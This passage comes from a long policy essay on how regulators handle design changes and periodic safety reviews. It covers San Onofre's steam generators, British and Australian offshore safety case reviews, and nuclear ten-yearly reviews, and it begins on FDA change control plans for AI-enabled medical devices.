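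This account of the rule is right, but it reveals a weakness. The eight criteria compare the old plant with the new plant as the designers understand it. A design that seems to be an improvement will tend to pass, and the criteria do not cover how bad the consequences would be if the designers were mistaken. The British scheme grades modifications by those consequences. San Onofre's generators would probably have gone in its top category, because a bad enough design could rupture tubes and release radioactivity, and the licensee would have to assume that nothing else limited the harm.

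Officials interviewed by the NRC Office of the Inspector General disagreed about whether a prior review would have caught the error. A former head of the NRC's western region thought that reviewers would have questioned a design criterion that allowed steam to make up 95% of the flow around the tubes, when no other plant exceeded 90%. He considered the generators "basically unlicensable". A former head of reactor regulation replied that the process can't stop a plant from buying bad equipment, and that about 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule without trouble. Both were speaking after the leak, when the problem was already known. The regional head also conceded that an amendment review does not validate a design, so prior review would at most have made it more likely that someone at San Onofre's regulator asked about the steam.

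### The screening dispute

Whether Edison should have applied for an amendment would have been in question even if the generators had worked perfectly. Edison maintained that it had followed the rule. When the NRC's special inspection team reported in July 2012, the company stressed the team's finding that Edison had appropriately reviewed the design changes, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. In its evaluation of the change of computer program, Edison reported that sample results from ABAQUS and ANSYS were within 1% of each other.

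In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2012), Friends of the Earth disputed that the inspectors had cleared Edison, arguing that the NRC's press release and executive summary had distorted the report's findings. The inspectors had left ten items unresolved, including Edison's handling of calculation methods.

In 2014 the NRC Office of the Inspector General found larger gaps. Edison's screening had omitted at least 14 changes to methods described in the safety report. Two NRC specialists who read the documents found unsupported general statements and thought that the 2009 inspectors should have noticed at least some of the problems. One said the documents would not have given him reasonable assurance that Edison could pass an inspection. But neither he nor the acting head of reactor regulation could tell whether Edison had needed a license amendment. The Inspector General concluded that there was no assurance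 that the NRC had reached the right answer in 2009.

The Inspector General also objected that inspectors had closed the question about ABAQUS because the NRC had approved the program for "similar" applications at other plants. The rule requires approval for the "intended" application.

The NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, its final response to Friends of the Earth's petition, was issued in October 2015 and states that Edison was entitled to conclude that it needed no amendment. It describes the ABAQUS matter as a minor violation, because the written evaluation had not shown that the NRC had approved the program for this use, although Edison later showed that the NRC had. With the reactors already closed, the review board decided that it was not worth doing further work to settle whether the other gaps were violations or would have required an amendment. The NRC therefore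 never established what a complete screening would have shown. Dean, who signed the decision, was also one of the three officials behind the lessons-learned review, so the two documents are not independent.

### Like for like

News reports and industry publications called San Onofre's new generators "like-for-like" replacements. According to Dapas and colleagues, the industry uses that phrase only for an identical item from the same vendor, with the same design, materials and manufacturing process. Installing one counts as maintenance, and 10 CFR 50.59 does not apply. The new generators were not identical to the old ones, and Edison did not treat them as identical.

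NEI 96-07 also recognises "equivalent" replacements, which differ from the original but do not alter its design functions. A plant can use that equivalence to justify screening a change out, and a description of a part's function can then be mistaken for a finding about risk. San Onofre's new generators had the same function as the old ones and supplied steam at the same power, in a casing of the same height, but their resistance to vibration was very different. The Australian crane motor was a similar case, and two checkpoints released under one product name could be another.

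In a safety rule, "like for like" should mean that the new part can fail only in ways the safety case already covers, and is no more likely to do so. The second, fifth and sixth criteria come close to this. But someone has to show with evidence that the new part meets this standard, and a plant that starts by considering the part's function may never do so.

### Who should do the grading

In both countries, the company that wants the change also classifies it. At San Onofre, Edison had made the classification a design requirement. A specification quoted by Friends of the Earth required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying replacement without prior NRC approval. The NRC saw nothing wrong with this. It considered a design that meets none of the eight criteria adequately safe, and NEI 96-07 expressly lets a plant redesign a change so that it needs no approval.

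The NRC's argument holds if the company applies the criteria correctly. A threshold can improve safety if it leads engineers to choose a less risky design. But once the contract requires a particular answer, neither the buyer nor the supplier has much reason to look for evidence against it. This can happen without dishonesty, and an NRC investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information.

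The main argument for letting companies classify their own changes is that there are too many for the NRC to approve each one in advance. American plants carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. The NRC instead inspects a sample every three years, usually after the work is done or under way. NRC officials told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that a 12-year review of such inspections had produced 138 findings, none particularly significant for safety. This is some evidence that self-classification generally works, though San Onofre shows that an inspection can miss a poor evaluation.

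Replacements of major components are much rarer. Since 1989, 59 plants had replaced their steam generators, six of them after a licence amendment, so reviewing every such replacement in advance would have required two or three reviews a year. The former regional head thought this would be worth the effort for major parts of the reactor's cooling system. A regulator could require advance review of changes to a few named components and let the company classify all other changes.

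For the rest, the NRC's trouble in 2014 suggests a second safeguard. The NRC could not say whether the 14 missing changes belonged in the screening, partly because 10 CFR 50.59 requires records only of the few changes that reach a full evaluation, not of those a plant screens out. Yet a company that wants to avoid the regulator has most to gain at the screening stage. A drafter who leaves classification to the duty holder should require it, before making any change it grades low, to write down the reasons for the grade in enough detail for someone else to dispute them.

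## Carrying out a five-yearly safety case review

A fixed review date gives a duty holder another chance to notice changes it wrongly graded as minor. Britain and Australia both require a review of offshore safety cases every five years. A British duty holder reviews its own case and sends the regulator a summary, which the regulator neither accepts nor rejects, whereas an Australian operator must submit a revised case for acceptance. Britain once had a similar but stricter rule.

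### The end of three-yearly resubmission

Under the 1992 Regulations, the duty holder for a British offshore installation had to resubmit its safety case for acceptance every three years. HSE consulted on a replacement in 2004, and new Regulations took effect on 6 April 2006. *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, explains that a case would now last for the installation's life without routine resubmission, but the duty holder would have to review it thoroughly at least every five years and submit material changes for acceptance. HSE also gained the power to order a review. CMS's earlier briefing on the consultation, *Proposed replacement of Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, noted that the proposal put no apparent limit on when, why or how often HSE could do so.

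HSE gave its reasons in a January 2004 impact assessment, quoted in its *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020). It wanted to relieve duty holders and itself of unnecessary burdens, make the safety case more valuable to the duty holder and encourage continuous improvement. It also wanted to move a significant share of its resources from assessing safety cases to inspection and verification, which it expected to do more for safety. The trade magazine Offshore reported in *UK safety reviewed* (2005) that HSE officials would visit installations more often.

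The reform reduced the paperwork. HSE estimated that a production installation with a 25-year life could reasonably have needed 16 submissions under the 1992 Regulations and 6 under their replacement. A three-year cycle alone produces eight resubmissions in 25 years, half of the 16. The longer cycle explains only part of the saving, because the reform also abolished separate safety cases for new designs, combined operations and abandonment.

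The cost is harder to establish. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* put the industry's compliance costs up to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, at the lower end of HSE's forecast. The regime was then less than three years old, so that figure can include little or nothing for resubmission and doesn't show what the reform saved.

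HSE concluded in 2020 that the reform had met all its objectives. The evidence is good on the number of submissions but weaker on the other objectives. HSE was reviewing its own reform, and it kept the review light because the 2015 Regulations had by then replaced the 2005 ones for every working installation. It surveyed duty holders, safety representatives and its own inspectors, and received 58 full or partial responses. The vast majority considered the safety case regime the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. HSE did not ask them whether a five-yearly review by the company finds as much as a three-yearly assessment by the regulator.

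### Who carries out the review, and when

Regulation 23 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now requires the duty holder to review the safety case within five years of its first acceptance, and then at suitable intervals of no more than five years.

A material change does not restart the five-year review period. HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change, according to its guidance page *Thorough Reviews*. If the operator of the example platform got its third compressor accepted in the fourth year, HSE would have looked at the fire calculations but perhaps not at the evacuation plan. The full review would still be due in the fifth year.

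HSE can order a review at any other time. It is most likely to do so if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation or how the company manages it.

Regulation 23 does not specify who should carry out the review. HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) tells inspectors to look for reviewers, or at least a team leader, who are independent of the people who routinely revise the case. The reviewers can be outside consultants or other employees of the same company. This modest independence prevents engineers from reviewing their own work, but everyone on the team may still depend on the operator for their pay.

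### What the reviewers examine

The review is meant to establish whether the safety case "continues to be fundamentally sound". According to HSE, reviewers should start with the basic assumptions and compare them with the installation's records, including those of closure tests on emergency valves, measured corrosion rates, abnormal events, safety systems that have been on override for a long time, and temporary repairs that nobody plans to make permanent.

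On the example platform, the reviewers would look at five years of valve closure tests. If the valves have slowed down, more gas will escape before they shut, and a fire could burn for longer than the time given in the safety case. They would also check whether the crew has become too large for the shelter, since an ageing platform often needs more maintenance workers.

Next, the reviewers collect past changes. HSE suggests using all the management-of-change records from the last five years and earlier revisions to the case, material or not. The reviewers should pay particular attention to changes that affected safety-critical controls, even indirectly. For instance, a new type of gas detector may change the smallest leak the platform can detect, and closing a walkway may lengthen an escape route. This is also when the reviewers should discover any cumulative change. Regulation 24 does not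 cover cumulative change, so the five-yearly review is the main protection against it.

The reviewers then compare the installation with newer standards and with industry practice on new installations. They also consider accidents elsewhere, safety alerts and recent research. The aim is to identify any improvement that is now reasonably practicable. The duty holder also has to confirm that the case is likely to remain adequate until the next review, so the reviewers need to know about planned changes and the expected condition of the wells.

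HSE expects the duty holder to consult the installation's safety representatives early enough for them to influence the result. People who use a valve every day may know it sticks before anyone sees a pattern in the test records.

HSE also says that duty holders should not use the review to respond to recent inspection findings, which could distort it, or as a substitute for keeping the safety case up to date. An operator that finds an error in the second year should correct it then.

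A thorough review normally leads to a decision by the regulator only if the duty holder concludes that something material has changed and submits a revision.

### What the regulator receives

The duty holder must send a summary of the review, including its results, within 28 days of finishing. HSE expects the summary to contain at least:

- confirmation that the review took place, when it started and how long it took
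- who led it, with their role in the company, and who carried it out
- how they carried it out, or which existing procedure they followed
- a summary of every resulting revision to the safety case
- which new regulations, standards or knowledge they considered, and what effect these had
- how the review was independent of the duty holder, if it was.

The deadline is slightly ambiguous. Regulation 23 requires the review within five years and allows another 28 days for the summary, but HSE's guidance describes both as due within five years. A cautious duty holder would finish at least a month early.

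HSE also uses the review to request an updated count of the equipment that contains oil or gas on each installation. It publishes these counts in a database on leaks. Operators use the resulting leak frequencies in their own risk assessments, so one company's review helps correct assumptions in other companies' safety cases.

The regulator acknowledges receipt of the summary and considers it for inspection. It does not assess the review or formally accept it. A duty holder therefore cannot treat the acknowledgement as evidence that the regulator agrees with the review's conclusions.

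Inspectors may choose to examine a company's review process about a year before a summary is due, or after receiving a poor one. If they do, they rate the process on a scale from exemplary to unacceptable, and a bad rating can lead to a letter, an enforcement notice or even prosecution.

### Onshore sites in Britain

Britain's onshore rules fall between its offshore review and the Australian system. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) apply to places such as refineries and chemical works. The operator of a site in the more hazardous "upper tier" must review its safety report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. The operator sends any revision to the regulator, which examines it and tells the operator its conclusions. The regulator does not formally accept the report, but it can stop a site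 from operating if the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

### Australia's five-yearly revision

Under Australia's regulation 2.32, an operator must submit a revised safety case in the last 14 days of each five-year period. The revision must describe how the operator will keep its control measures in working order. NOPSEMA also expects evidence from the previous five years showing whether the original assumptions were right. The operator should update its hazard studies, take account of ageing, and check that suppliers will still support its control systems, including their software.

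The work is much the same as in a British review, but in Australia the regulator, NOPSEMA, decides whether the result is good enough. If NOPSEMA rejects the revision, or the operator fails to submit one, it can withdraw its acceptance of the existing case. It must first give at least 30 days' notice and let the operator respond in writing. If NOPSEMA withdraws acceptance, the operator must immediately make the facility safe and stop work. The operator can start again only with a new safety case, because it no longer has one to revise. NOPSEMA regards withdrawal as a sanction for extreme circumstances.

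Before June 2025 the rule had a flaw, because another five-year period began each time NOPSEMA accepted a revised case. Suppose NOPSEMA first accepted a safety case in 2010, then accepted revisions in 2012 for new process plant and in 2013 for a reorganisation. Full revisions would have fallen due in 2015, 2017 and 2018, even though a case fully revised in 2015 would hardly have been out of date by 2017. An operator that kept its case up to date would therefore have faced more full revisions than one that rarely revised it, and would have had a reason to delay changes or combine them.

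The current rule counts the five years from the first acceptance. A revision made during that time, such as one for a new compressor, does not postpone the five-yearly revision or start a new cycle. This is now close to the British position. The change raised the question of how to treat cycles already running. In follow-up questions recorded in NOPSEMA's information session presentation *Safety Cases*, the industry body AEP asked whether the period would run from the first acceptance or the most recent one.

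The regulation and NOPSEMA's guidance also date the five-year periods differently. The regulation's periods run consecutively, while the guidance's timeline counts each later period from the acceptance of the last five-yearly revision. If every acceptance took four months, the two methods would put the fourth revision's due dates a year apart. To prevent this, a rule should specify fixed anniversaries or state which acceptance starts a new period.

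### What each model can catch

Some of the best evidence on how British reviews work in practice concerns floating vessels that produce or store oil. *Integrity Management of FPSOs/FSUs* (2025), published by the regulator HSE, lists problems that HSE and its environmental counterpart found during recent interventions. Hulls had corroded beyond their design allowances. Some vessels had exceeded their structural loading limits, or their operators had not updated the limits for the vessel's current condition. Levels of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, were significantly higher than previously assessed. Operators had repeatedly deferred maintenance until the backlog became insurmountable, and some had failed to comply with their safety cases, particularly late in a vessel's life.

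A thorough review should find several of these problems, because measurements had contradicted an assumption. HSE responded by telling duty holders to make their review process more effective. The concern was not new, since *Safety cases*, an HSE web page for duty holders, lists a 2009 information sheet on taking account of ageing in thorough reviews. HSE did not report how many vessels had each problem or when their operators had last reviewed their cases, so the findings do not give a failure rate for reviews. They do show that serious discrepancies can persist under self-review.

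The Australian model would have had a better chance of catching the outdated assumptions. Under that model, an operator whose hull had corroded faster than predicted would have had to present its evidence to a regulator that could reject the case. A British operator can reach a convenient conclusion and report it in a summary that the regulator does not assess. This matters most on an old installation, where an honest review might require expensive repairs.

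Acceptance is a weaker check on whether the operator has told the truth or follows its own procedures. HSE's guidance to its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, stated that accepting a case "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors make a professional judgement based on the information in the case, and they do not verify that information as part of the decision. NOPSEMA can request independent validation of a revised safety case only if the operator proposes to modify or decommission the facility, so a five-yearly revision that proposes neither goes without it. If the operator's corrosion figures are wrong, the regulator may accept an argument based on them.

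An inspector aboard the vessel can find problems that a reader of the document would miss, such as a crew that ignores a good safety case. This is the strongest justification for the 2005 reform, which gave HSE more time for inspection. The floating-vessel findings partly support this justification, since they came from the regulators' interventions.

Resubmission may also affect how companies write their cases. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, complained that safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages satisfy the regulator's specialists but go unread by most of the workforce. They were consultants giving a professional opinion and did not measure readership. They proposed shorter cases, built around the safety-critical controls and linked to more detailed documents. If cases are this long because companies write them for specialists, frequent assessment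 could make them more complete but less useful to the people who run the platform. However, Britain still had long cases after it ended routine resubmission, so the three-year cycle cannot be the only reason for their length.

Thompson and Taylor also claimed that, once the regulator has accepted a case, it can comment only on material changes and failures to comply with the case. That overlooks HSE's power to order a review. But HSE needs a reason to use this power, while NOPSEMA receives a revised case every five years whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

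NOPSEMA also updated its guidance in December 2024, mainly to explain in more detail what it expects from these revisions, according to its *Revision to Guidance Note* (2025). Requiring operators to submit a revised case does not ensure a thorough review if they are unsure what to include.

A drafter could combine the two models by letting companies review most safety cases themselves and requiring the regulator's acceptance where self-review is least reliable. Installations past their original design life are one example. HSE already expects a formal assessment at that point and warns that the operator may need to submit a material change. A stricter rule would require the operator to submit the whole safety case for acceptance, even if the assessment found nothing wrong.

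## Carrying out a ten-yearly nuclear safety review

A British offshore operator reviews its own safety case and sends the regulator a summary. A nuclear plant's periodic safety review covers much more. The company re-examines the plant, the calculations behind its safety case and the company's own organisation, usually every ten years. It compares all three with current standards and commits to improvements by set dates. The United States has no such review and relies on continuous oversight.

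### Why ten years, and which standards

The standard description of the process is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called SSG-25, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2013. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body that writes safety guides for its member states, and countries can adapt the recommendations in SSG-25. The agency has drafted a successor, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, which has reached the member-state comment stage, according to *DS535*, a status page kept by the German reactor safety organisation GRS. British guidance issued in June 2026 still refers to the 2013 edition.

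The IAEA chose ten years because in that time standards and methods of analysis are likely to change, equipment to age, small modifications to add up, and experienced staff to leave. The area around the plant may also change. With a much longer interval, the company could also lose the people who remember the previous review. The draft also says companies should not set the interval by the refuelling cycle, even at plants that replace whole reactor modules. New hardware does not remove the need to re-examine the site, the staff and the analysis.

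Reviewers compare the plant with its licensing basis, meaning the requirements and commitments on which the regulator licensed it, and with current safety standards and operating practices. Suppose a plant opened in 1985 with backup generators that could survive a four-metre flood, as its licence required. If engineers now expect floods of five metres, the plant meets its licensing basis but not current safety standards. The American rule on modifications, 10 CFR 50.59, would not reveal this problem, because nobody has proposed a change.

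If a plant fails the second comparison, the company has to make the improvements that are reasonably practicable and justify leaving any remaining gaps.

### Agreeing the scope

Before the review starts, the company and the regulator agree on a "basis document". It sets out the scope, method and milestones, the standards reviewers will use, and how they will rank and resolve their findings. Agreeing on the standards first makes it harder for the company to choose lenient ones after seeing the results.

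The basis document also sets cut-off dates, after which reviewers ignore new information and changes to standards. The IAEA expects the whole process to take up to three years, and less for later reviews, so without a cut-off the teams might work to different versions of the same standard. With a cut-off, a review can be slightly out of date when it finishes, but the company still has to deal with urgent new information through its other procedures.

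### Reviewing fourteen safety factors

The IAEA divides the work into 14 "safety factors" in five groups. This is the list in the draft:

| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| The plant | 1. Plant design<br>2. Actual condition of structures, systems and components<br>3. Equipment qualification<br>4. Ageing |
| Safety analysis | 5. Deterministic safety analysis<br>6. Probabilistic safety assessment<br>7. Hazard analysis |
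| Performance and experience | 8. Safety performance<br>9. Feedback of operating experience |
| Management | 10. Organisation, the management system and safety culture<br>11. Operational limits and conditions and operating procedures<br>12. Human factors<br>13. Emergency planning |
| The environment | 14. Radiological impact on the environment |

Equipment qualification is evidence that equipment will work in accident conditions, such as heat and steam. Engineers use deterministic analysis to check whether the plant could cope if a particular accident happened, and probabilistic assessment to estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to serious damage.

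Countries may group the factors differently as long as the review stays comprehensive. In Britain, ONR's list for inspectors has ten factors, with the safety analysis under a single heading, "fault analysis".

The review separates a plant's design from its actual condition because old safety cases often confuse the two. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, criticised safety cases that described old aircraft as they were designed and ignored their age. ONR reproduces his criticisms in its guide to safety cases, and its earlier guidance recommended walking round the plant to check that the documents match it.

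Teams usually work on several factors at once. They record both strengths, where the plant matches current good practice, and shortfalls. A shortfall may be a failure to meet current standards, a breach of the licensing basis, or a mismatch between the documents and what people do. The draft separates the remedies more clearly than the 2013 guide. A breach of the licensing basis needs a "corrective action", and the company must act immediately, even if the review is unfinished. A failure to meet newer standards calls for a "safety improvement", which can be subject to a test of what is reasonably practicable.

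### Ranking the findings and combining them

Reviewers then use deterministic and probabilistic methods to judge how much each shortfall matters. ONR's *LC 15*, an inspection guide from December 2025, tells inspectors to check that the company has quantified the risk from each shortfall and will first address those that contribute most to the overall risk. Its predecessor, ONR's *LC15 Periodic Review* (2019), warned inspectors not to accept a purely probabilistic argument for doing nothing. A calculation can make the risk of a rare accident look negligible even when nobody knows how rare the accident is.

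Ranking findings one at a time can miss how they interact, so the company also makes a global assessment of the plant. This assessment considers all the strengths, shortfalls and proposed improvements together, including the connections between safety factors.

At the plant with the flood problem, for example, the team reviewing hazards might report that a five-metre flood would disable the generators. The emergency planning team might count a portable pump as a strength, because workers could connect it if the generators failed. The team reviewing the organisation might find that night shifts are two people short. Each finding looks manageable alone, but together they mean that a flood at night could disable the generators when too few people are on shift to connect the pump, so the pump does not offset the generators' vulnerability to flooding.

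The global assessment can also make shortfalls cheaper to fix. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) recommended looking for common causes of several shortfalls, such as poor maintenance, and for single solutions that improve several systems, such as a better electrical supply.

### Committing to a dated plan

The company turns the results into an implementation plan with a schedule agreed with the regulator. The regulator examines the report, can ask for further improvements and decides whether the licensing basis remains valid.

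The draft is stricter about this plan than the 2013 guide is. The company must approve the money and staff for the work, explain any decision to carry out an improvement in stages, and finish most improvements "far in advance" of the next review. The company should then update the plant's safety analysis, procedures and training to match, because an upgrade left out of the safety case creates a mismatch between the plant and its documents that the next review would have to find.

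### Licence Condition 15 in Britain

Licence Condition 15 requires holders of British nuclear site licences to set up and follow an adequate system for reviewing their safety cases regularly and methodically, but it does not specify a ten-year interval. In the European Union, Directive 2014/87/Euratom requires member states to ensure that licence holders reassess the safety of their nuclear installations at least every ten years.

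In Britain, the ten-year interval comes from guidance. The licensee sets the dates, and ONR expects a robust justification for any gap longer than ten years. ONR can direct a licensee to carry out a review, but it rarely does. It usually relies on its powers under the licensee's own arrangements. For instance, if those arrangements give a date for the next review, ONR can enforce it.

A licensee may bring a review forward, perhaps to coincide with a major inspection. Under the 2022 guidance, an early review restarted the ten-year period only if it covered everything a full review would. ONR may accept a completely revised safety case instead of a review if the work behind it was equally broad. The next review is then due ten years after the licensee adopts that case.

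ONR's illustrative timetable for a high-hazard plant runs for about five years:

| Time | What the licensee does | What ONR does |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before submission | Completes its plan for the review | May discuss the scope |
| One year before submission | Identifies significant improvements and starts work on them | Warns of problems it expects |
| Submission | Submits the review and a progress report | May begin its own assessment |
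| Nine months after submission | Receives any findings | Provides findings, if it has assessed the review |
| One year after submission (the "Decision Date") | Should usually have completed the necessary improvements, and confirms how it will deal with ONR's findings | Gives its view of the review and states its regulatory intentions |
| Three years after submission | Confirms that all outstanding work is complete, apart from agreed exceptions | May publish a closing report |

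ONR can choose to give a British periodic safety review a detailed assessment, a light inspection or no assessment, depending on the hazard and how much the plant has changed. The review is therefore less certain to be scrutinised than an Australian offshore revision, which NOPSEMA has to accept or reject. But ONR has usually discussed the scope and the main problems with the licensee well before submission.

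ONR is also trying to make these documents shorter. A government-commissioned taskforce called for a fundamental reset of nuclear safety cases, and in June 2026 ONR merged its guides on safety cases and periodic reviews. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that companies use to run their plants safely. The new guide leaves out much of the old detail, including some of the deadlines below, but ONR considers the expected standards fundamentally unchanged.

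### Findings that stay open

Under the 2022 guide, licensees were meant to complete all improvements by the Decision Date. If that was not reasonably practicable, they had another two years, and needed a strong case to take longer, such as a long wait for specially made equipment. ONR recorded its findings in a database and tracked them until the licensee had dealt with them. Recommendations left over from an earlier review had to appear in the next one, with very strong arguments for the delay.

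Some shortfalls may stay open permanently. A licensee can argue that modifying the plant is physically impossible, that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, or that the plant will close before the work could be finished. ONR accepted the third argument only if the licensee had guaranteed the closure date, for example in a letter. Otherwise the licensee had to assume at least ten more years of operation when weighing costs against benefits. This stopped licensees from repeatedly avoiding upgrades on the grounds that a plant might soon close.

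If a review finds a serious shortfall, ONR expects the licensee to act at once, without waiting for the review to finish or for the improvement plan. This may mean shutting down the plant. If a licensee can't show that the plant will be safe for the next ten years, it must have an adequate safety case for the time being and a strategy for managing safety until a definite shutdown date.

If a licensee makes too little progress, ONR can serve an improvement notice, direct a further review or order the plant to stop operating. But Licence Condition 15 does not make a safety case lapse when an improvement is late, so ONR has to decide to act. A drafter who wants a firmer rule could specify in the improvement plan what must stop if a deadline passes.

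### France's 900-megawatt reactors

EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, runs 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts each. They were designed on the assumption that they would run for 40 years, so the fourth ten-yearly review was used to decide whether they could run for longer. Because the reactors are so similar, EDF and the nuclear regulator, then called ASN, first reviewed the issues common to all of them and then examined each reactor separately. The IAEA permits this for plants of the same design, as long as the company reviews local conditions separately.

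The common phase began in 2013 and ended in February 2021, when ASN set the conditions for ten more years of operation. EDF had to bring the older reactors closer to the benchmark, a much newer type of reactor called the EPR, though they could not match it in every respect. The required upgrades included extra cooling for spent fuel, better protection against extreme floods, heat and earthquakes, and ways to contain a molten core and remove its heat without releasing gas from the containment building.

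Tricastin 1 was the first reactor to go through the individual phase. In 2019, EDF shut it down for the ten-yearly inspection and the first upgrades, and ASN approved its continued operation in 2023, after a public inquiry. EDF was to install the remaining upgrades later, and the reviews of the other reactors were due to continue until about 2031.

In 2020 EDF put the cost of its wider refurbishment programme at €49.4 billion for 2014 to 2025. That covered its whole fleet and a lot of ordinary maintenance, so it is an upper limit on the review's cost in those years, and probably far above the actual cost.

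Because the French review compared the reactors with current standards, ASN could require major upgrades without proof that they had deteriorated or breached their licences. But the process was slow. The common phase alone took about seven years, more than twice the time the IAEA allows for an entire review, and the reactors kept running throughout.

### Cracked graphite between reviews

Some kinds of ageing are too fast or unpredictable for a ten-year review cycle. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have cores built from thousands of graphite bricks. The graphite slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, and the bricks form the channels for the fuel and control rods. Radiation gradually makes the bricks lose weight and crack, and the operator can't replace them. The main concern is that an earthquake could distort a badly cracked core and stop the control rods from entering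 it.

In March 2018 EDF's British subsidiary shut down Reactor 3 at Hunterston B, in Scotland, to inspect its graphite core. The company estimated that the core had about 370 cracks, above the safety case's limit of 350. The accepted safety case no longer covered the core's condition, even though nobody had modified the reactor and no periodic review was due. EDF had to produce a new case showing that the reactor could still shut down safely in an earthquake. ONR allowed a restart in August 2020, for about six months of operation. Reactor 3 closed permanently in November 2021.

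ONR's 2019 guide provided for this situation by expecting licensees to carry out short-term reviews, for instance during planned shutdowns, and "exceptional (or reactive)" reviews, as well as the ten-yearly review. A change in a known form of ageing, or the discovery of a new one, could trigger an exceptional review. The 2022 guide also recommended interim reviews of any component that might change significantly between the main reviews. Interim reviews of the plant would normally take place every one to three years, partly to check the cumulative effect of modifications.

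The limit of 350 cracks gave EDF a clear trigger. Engineers had worked out in advance how much damage the safety case allowed for, so EDF could compare the inspection count with that limit. Without it, EDF might have spent months arguing about whether the cracking was significant while the reactor kept running. The old evidence did not cover a core with more than 350 cracks, so it could not settle whether a core with 370 was dangerous. ONR then approved a limited period of operation on new evidence.

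### The American alternative

The American regulator, the NRC, does not require a periodic safety review. It initially licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time. Between these decisions, it stations inspectors at the plants, monitors their performance and investigates problems that may affect several plants at once. It can also order upgrades, which it calls "backfits".

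The NRC has concluded that this system already achieves the goals of a periodic safety review, according to *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, a page from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded largely by the electricity industry. Those goals include finding any component that could limit a plant's life and comparing the plant with modern standards to identify worthwhile improvements. The NRC argues that it reviews plants thoroughly before they start, while they operate and before it extends their licences.

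This is a strong argument. If a type of valve proves unreliable, the NRC can raise the problem with every affected plant straight away, whereas a company that waited for its periodic review might not get to it for years. The IAEA accepts that a continuous programme can achieve the same results as a periodic review if its scope, frequency, depth and rigour are sufficient. A continuous programme can also spare a company from making many upgrades at once.

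It is less clear whether the American programme meets those conditions, particularly the comparison with current standards. The NRC's review for licence renewal concentrates on the ageing of long-lived components with no moving parts, such as reactor vessels and pipes. The NRC presumes that ordinary oversight has kept the rest of the licensing basis adequate. A plant can therefore get another 20 years without anyone systematically comparing its whole design with the standards for a new plant.

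The burden of proof differs too. Before requiring most upgrades, the NRC must show that they would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The exceptions include upgrades needed for adequate protection of the public or to make a plant comply with existing rules. In Britain the licensee has to identify the gap and, if it wants to leave it open, show that the cost of closing it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An improvement whose benefits are uncertain is therefore more likely to go ahead in Britain. Defenders of the American rule can reply that it stops regulators from imposing expensive changes that do little for safety.

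Another objection is that separate reviews may never assess the plant as a whole. The IAEA noted in its 2013 guide that routine and special reviews do not always take full account of new standards, the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications, or plans for future operation. ONR lets licensees spread much of the work over the ten years but still expects them to combine the results in a periodic safety review. It explained in its 2022 guide that separate reviews were unlikely to demonstrate safety for the next ten years.

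In July 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, an NRC task force recommended a rule requiring plants to reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The NRC instead set up a continuing process in which its staff assess new information about natural hazards. That process can respond sooner than a ten-yearly review, but it relies on NRC staff to notice what has changed, while the proposed rule would have required every plant to check.

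## Authorising future changes in advance: the medical software model

Offshore and nuclear regulators usually assess a change when the company is about to make it, or years later at a periodic review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can also authorise some changes long before they happen. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

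### Why the problem reached medicine early

Companies have sold AI-enabled medical devices in the United States since 1995, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of these devices authorised by the FDA grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,200 by mid-2025. Manufacturers can often improve them by retraining them on new patient data.

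American law slowed such improvements. A manufacturer generally must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A retrained model may read the same X-ray differently, so a company that retrained its model four times a year might have needed a new submission each time. A device that kept learning while in use was even harder to regulate, because it could become different from the version FDA had reviewed without anyone deciding to change it. The safest course for a manufacturer was to freeze the model, even if that left known errors in place.

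FDA proposed the plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress put them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to every kind of device, and manufacturers don't have to use it, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

Congress included two protections. The first, quoted in CustomsMobile's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, is that a plan can be cleared only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't sell an inadequate device by promising to improve it later.

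The second concerns comparisons between devices. Most manufacturers reach the market by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The official text on govinfo requires them to compare it with the version of the predicate that FDA reviewed, not a version its maker later changed under a plan. Without this rule, each new device could be compared with software FDA had never reviewed, and standards could slip a little each time.

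### The three parts of a plan

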